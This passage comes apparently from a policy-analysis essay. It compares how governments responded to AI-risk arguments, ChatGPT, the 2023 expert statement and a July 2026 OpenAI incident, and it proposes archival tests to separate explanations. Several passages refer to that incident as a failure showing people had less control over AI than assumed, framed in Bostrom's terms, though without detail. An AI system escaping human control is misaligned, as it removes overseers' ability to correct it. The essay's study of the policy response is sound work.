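Some institutions were already concerned about AI risk, so their concern could not rise much in 2026. The Vatican had called for a slowdown two months before the incident, and the UN already had a scientific panel, which published a brief on the incident in September.

Arguments alone do not seem to have changed minds. *Superintelligence* made the case more fully than anything officials read later, but the first moment, when it was published, apparently brought the smallest response. Researchers did respond, and in July 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, to 37 projects. But the White House council did not address the subject until 2016, or JASON until 2017, and both played it down.

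The argument still affected how people interpreted later events. The UN's panel, for example, explained the 2026 incident in terms close to Bostrom's. Without that reasoning, the incident would have looked like an ordinary cyberattack by an unusual attacker.

The events of 2023 give more support to the view that speakers matter. Britain announced the Bletchley summit eight days after the expert statement, and Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement in September. But Britain had announced its £100 million taskforce in April, five weeks before the statement, and Rishi Sunak had already discussed existential threats from AI with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Ministers did not give the taskforce a clearer focus on safety until June. The statement may have sped up a response that had started without it.

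An explanation based on events correctly predicts a response to ChatGPT, but it also predicts a strong response to the 2026 incident, which fits Birkland's definition much better. That incident drew intense attention, yet Congress had passed no law on loss of control by early December 2026. California enacted its law in September 2025, and Congress created the Pentagon's AGI committee in December 2025, both without any comparable event.

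Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a theory that may explain why extensive attention to AI risk led to little change. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that policy can stay the same for long periods because a "policy monopoly" controls how people define an issue and who decides on it. In Congress, party leaders who thought the fears about AI were exaggerated decided which bills reached the floor.

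### Why the comparison is rough

The 2023 statement came exactly six months after ChatGPT, so the one-year periods following them overlap by six months. The Security Council's first meeting on AI, the UN's advisory body and the Bletchley summit all fall in the overlap. GPT-4, the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation came between ChatGPT and the statement. The one-year cutoff is also arbitrary. European ministers gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, nine days before the statement's year ended and almost six months after ChatGPT's year had ended.

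The American government had also begun to act before the 2026 incident. Fatimah reports that in June Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their release, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government was acting on fears about national security and hackers, so these steps mostly addressed misuse, but they gave officials practice in dealing with the companies.

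AI capability rose throughout, and that alone may have pushed institutions past some threshold of concern. DeLeo and colleagues note that statistics about a problem can have much the same effect as a sudden event if they worsen fast enough. However, capability also rose quickly in 2024 and 2025, when several governments were retreating from AI safety, so any explanation of that retreat has to include politics.

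Preparation probably explains some of the speed. Members of Congress can hardly have worked out a new shutdown power in the two days after OpenAI's announcement. The European Union could add rules for general-purpose models quickly in 2023 because it had been negotiating the AI Act since 2021. In 2014 an official who wanted to act would have found few detailed proposals. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) applied Kingdon's theory to catastrophic AI risk and complained that researchers were still proposing policies without studying how governments adopt them.

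So the four moments differed both in what happened and in how much groundwork people had already done. ChatGPT might have led to far less if it had been released in 2014, when there were no safety researchers in government, few advocates in Washington and no draft law to amend.

### Predictions that society would respond

Some people in the AI safety movement had predicted that governments would act once the danger became visible. The philosopher Stefan Schubert had warned of "sleepwalk bias", the habit of assuming that people won't react to signs of a coming disaster. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, thought events had confirmed this view. He took Joe Biden's executive order on AI and the new safety summits as evidence that strong regulation would come by default, and wanted advocates to focus on making it well designed.

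One reader, Harrison Durland, replied that action might still "get delayed, watered down, and/or diverted". He was closer to the truth about America over the next two years. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Congress passed no substitute. Barnett was right that governments would not ignore the subject, but he also expected policymakers to adjust the strictness of their rules as evidence came in. Several governments moved towards looser rules in 2025, even as the evidence of risk grew.

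In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Anton Leicht concluded that "the policy window was too small for the ambitions thrown at it". He argued that the window after ChatGPT opened before the most dangerous capabilities existed, so advocates had to describe future harms vividly to win support. When some of those harms did not appear on time, the advocates lost credibility. They had also asked companies to bear immediate costs for benefits that nobody would notice for years, which helped their opponents organise.

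Leicht thought government safety institutes were the best thing to come out of the period. They drew little opposition, built up expertise and would be well placed to advise when the next opportunity to make policy came. He would have put more effort into them and left most binding rules until the risks were more tangible.

His diagnosis holds up well, but his advice is harder to judge. California passed SB 53 nine months after his essay, building on the failed SB 1047, so an early defeat did not prevent a later law. The 2026 incident was the tangible risk he wanted to wait for, but Congress still had not acted by December. He acknowledged that waiting makes less sense if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps, because there may be no warning big enough to make new policy possible again.

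Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, that lasting global rules may emerge only from a crisis, when doing nothing becomes worse for governments than working together. One of the crises they imagined was a failure that clearly showed people had less control over AI than they had assumed.

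The paper came out in March 2026, and four months later the OpenAI incident exposed such a gap. The Security Council met, but governments agreed on no binding global rules. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that the incident did too little damage to count as a crisis. They may be right, but their claim can't be tested unless they specify in advance how bad a crisis has to be. Governments also agreed to limit CFCs before they had proof of damage, so a crisis is not always necessary.

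Four days after OpenAI's announcement, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the incident had blown the window "right open", but that the window would not last, just as the one after ChatGPT had not. By early December, attention had lasted more than four months, helped by new warnings and an election.

### Records that could separate the explanations

The easiest test would be to count words in parliamentary records. DeLeo and colleagues counted references to infectious diseases in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times* from 1995 to 2020 and compared them with the number of cases. Researchers could do the same for phrases such as "loss of control" and "superintelligence", using daily counts and adding members' press releases, which continue during the August break. References should jump after 21 July 2026 if the incident mattered most, or after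 8 September if Coxon did. A steady rise in line with AI's test scores would suggest that AI's growing capability mattered most.

It would be just as useful to know who was speaking. If most of the references came from members who had raised the subject before, the incident mainly gave them a better chance to be heard. It is more likely to have changed minds if most came from members who were new to the subject.

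Interviews could reveal doubts that officials kept out of their speeches, but people remember dramatic events and famous names best. If asked in 2030 what changed their mind in 2023, an official will probably say ChatGPT or Hinton, even if the real cause was a routine briefing two months earlier. Researchers would do better to interview officials soon after an event, and again later to see whether their accounts have changed.

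Papers written at the time avoid this problem. The public can request American presidential records five years after a president leaves office, so many of Biden's should become available from 2030. British government papers normally reach the National Archives after 20 years, so those on the Bletchley summit should arrive in about 2043. Drafts of the kill-switch bill could appear much sooner if its sponsors chose to release them. If a draft dates from before July 2026, the incident did not give the sponsors the idea, though it may have persuaded them that colleagues would finally listen.
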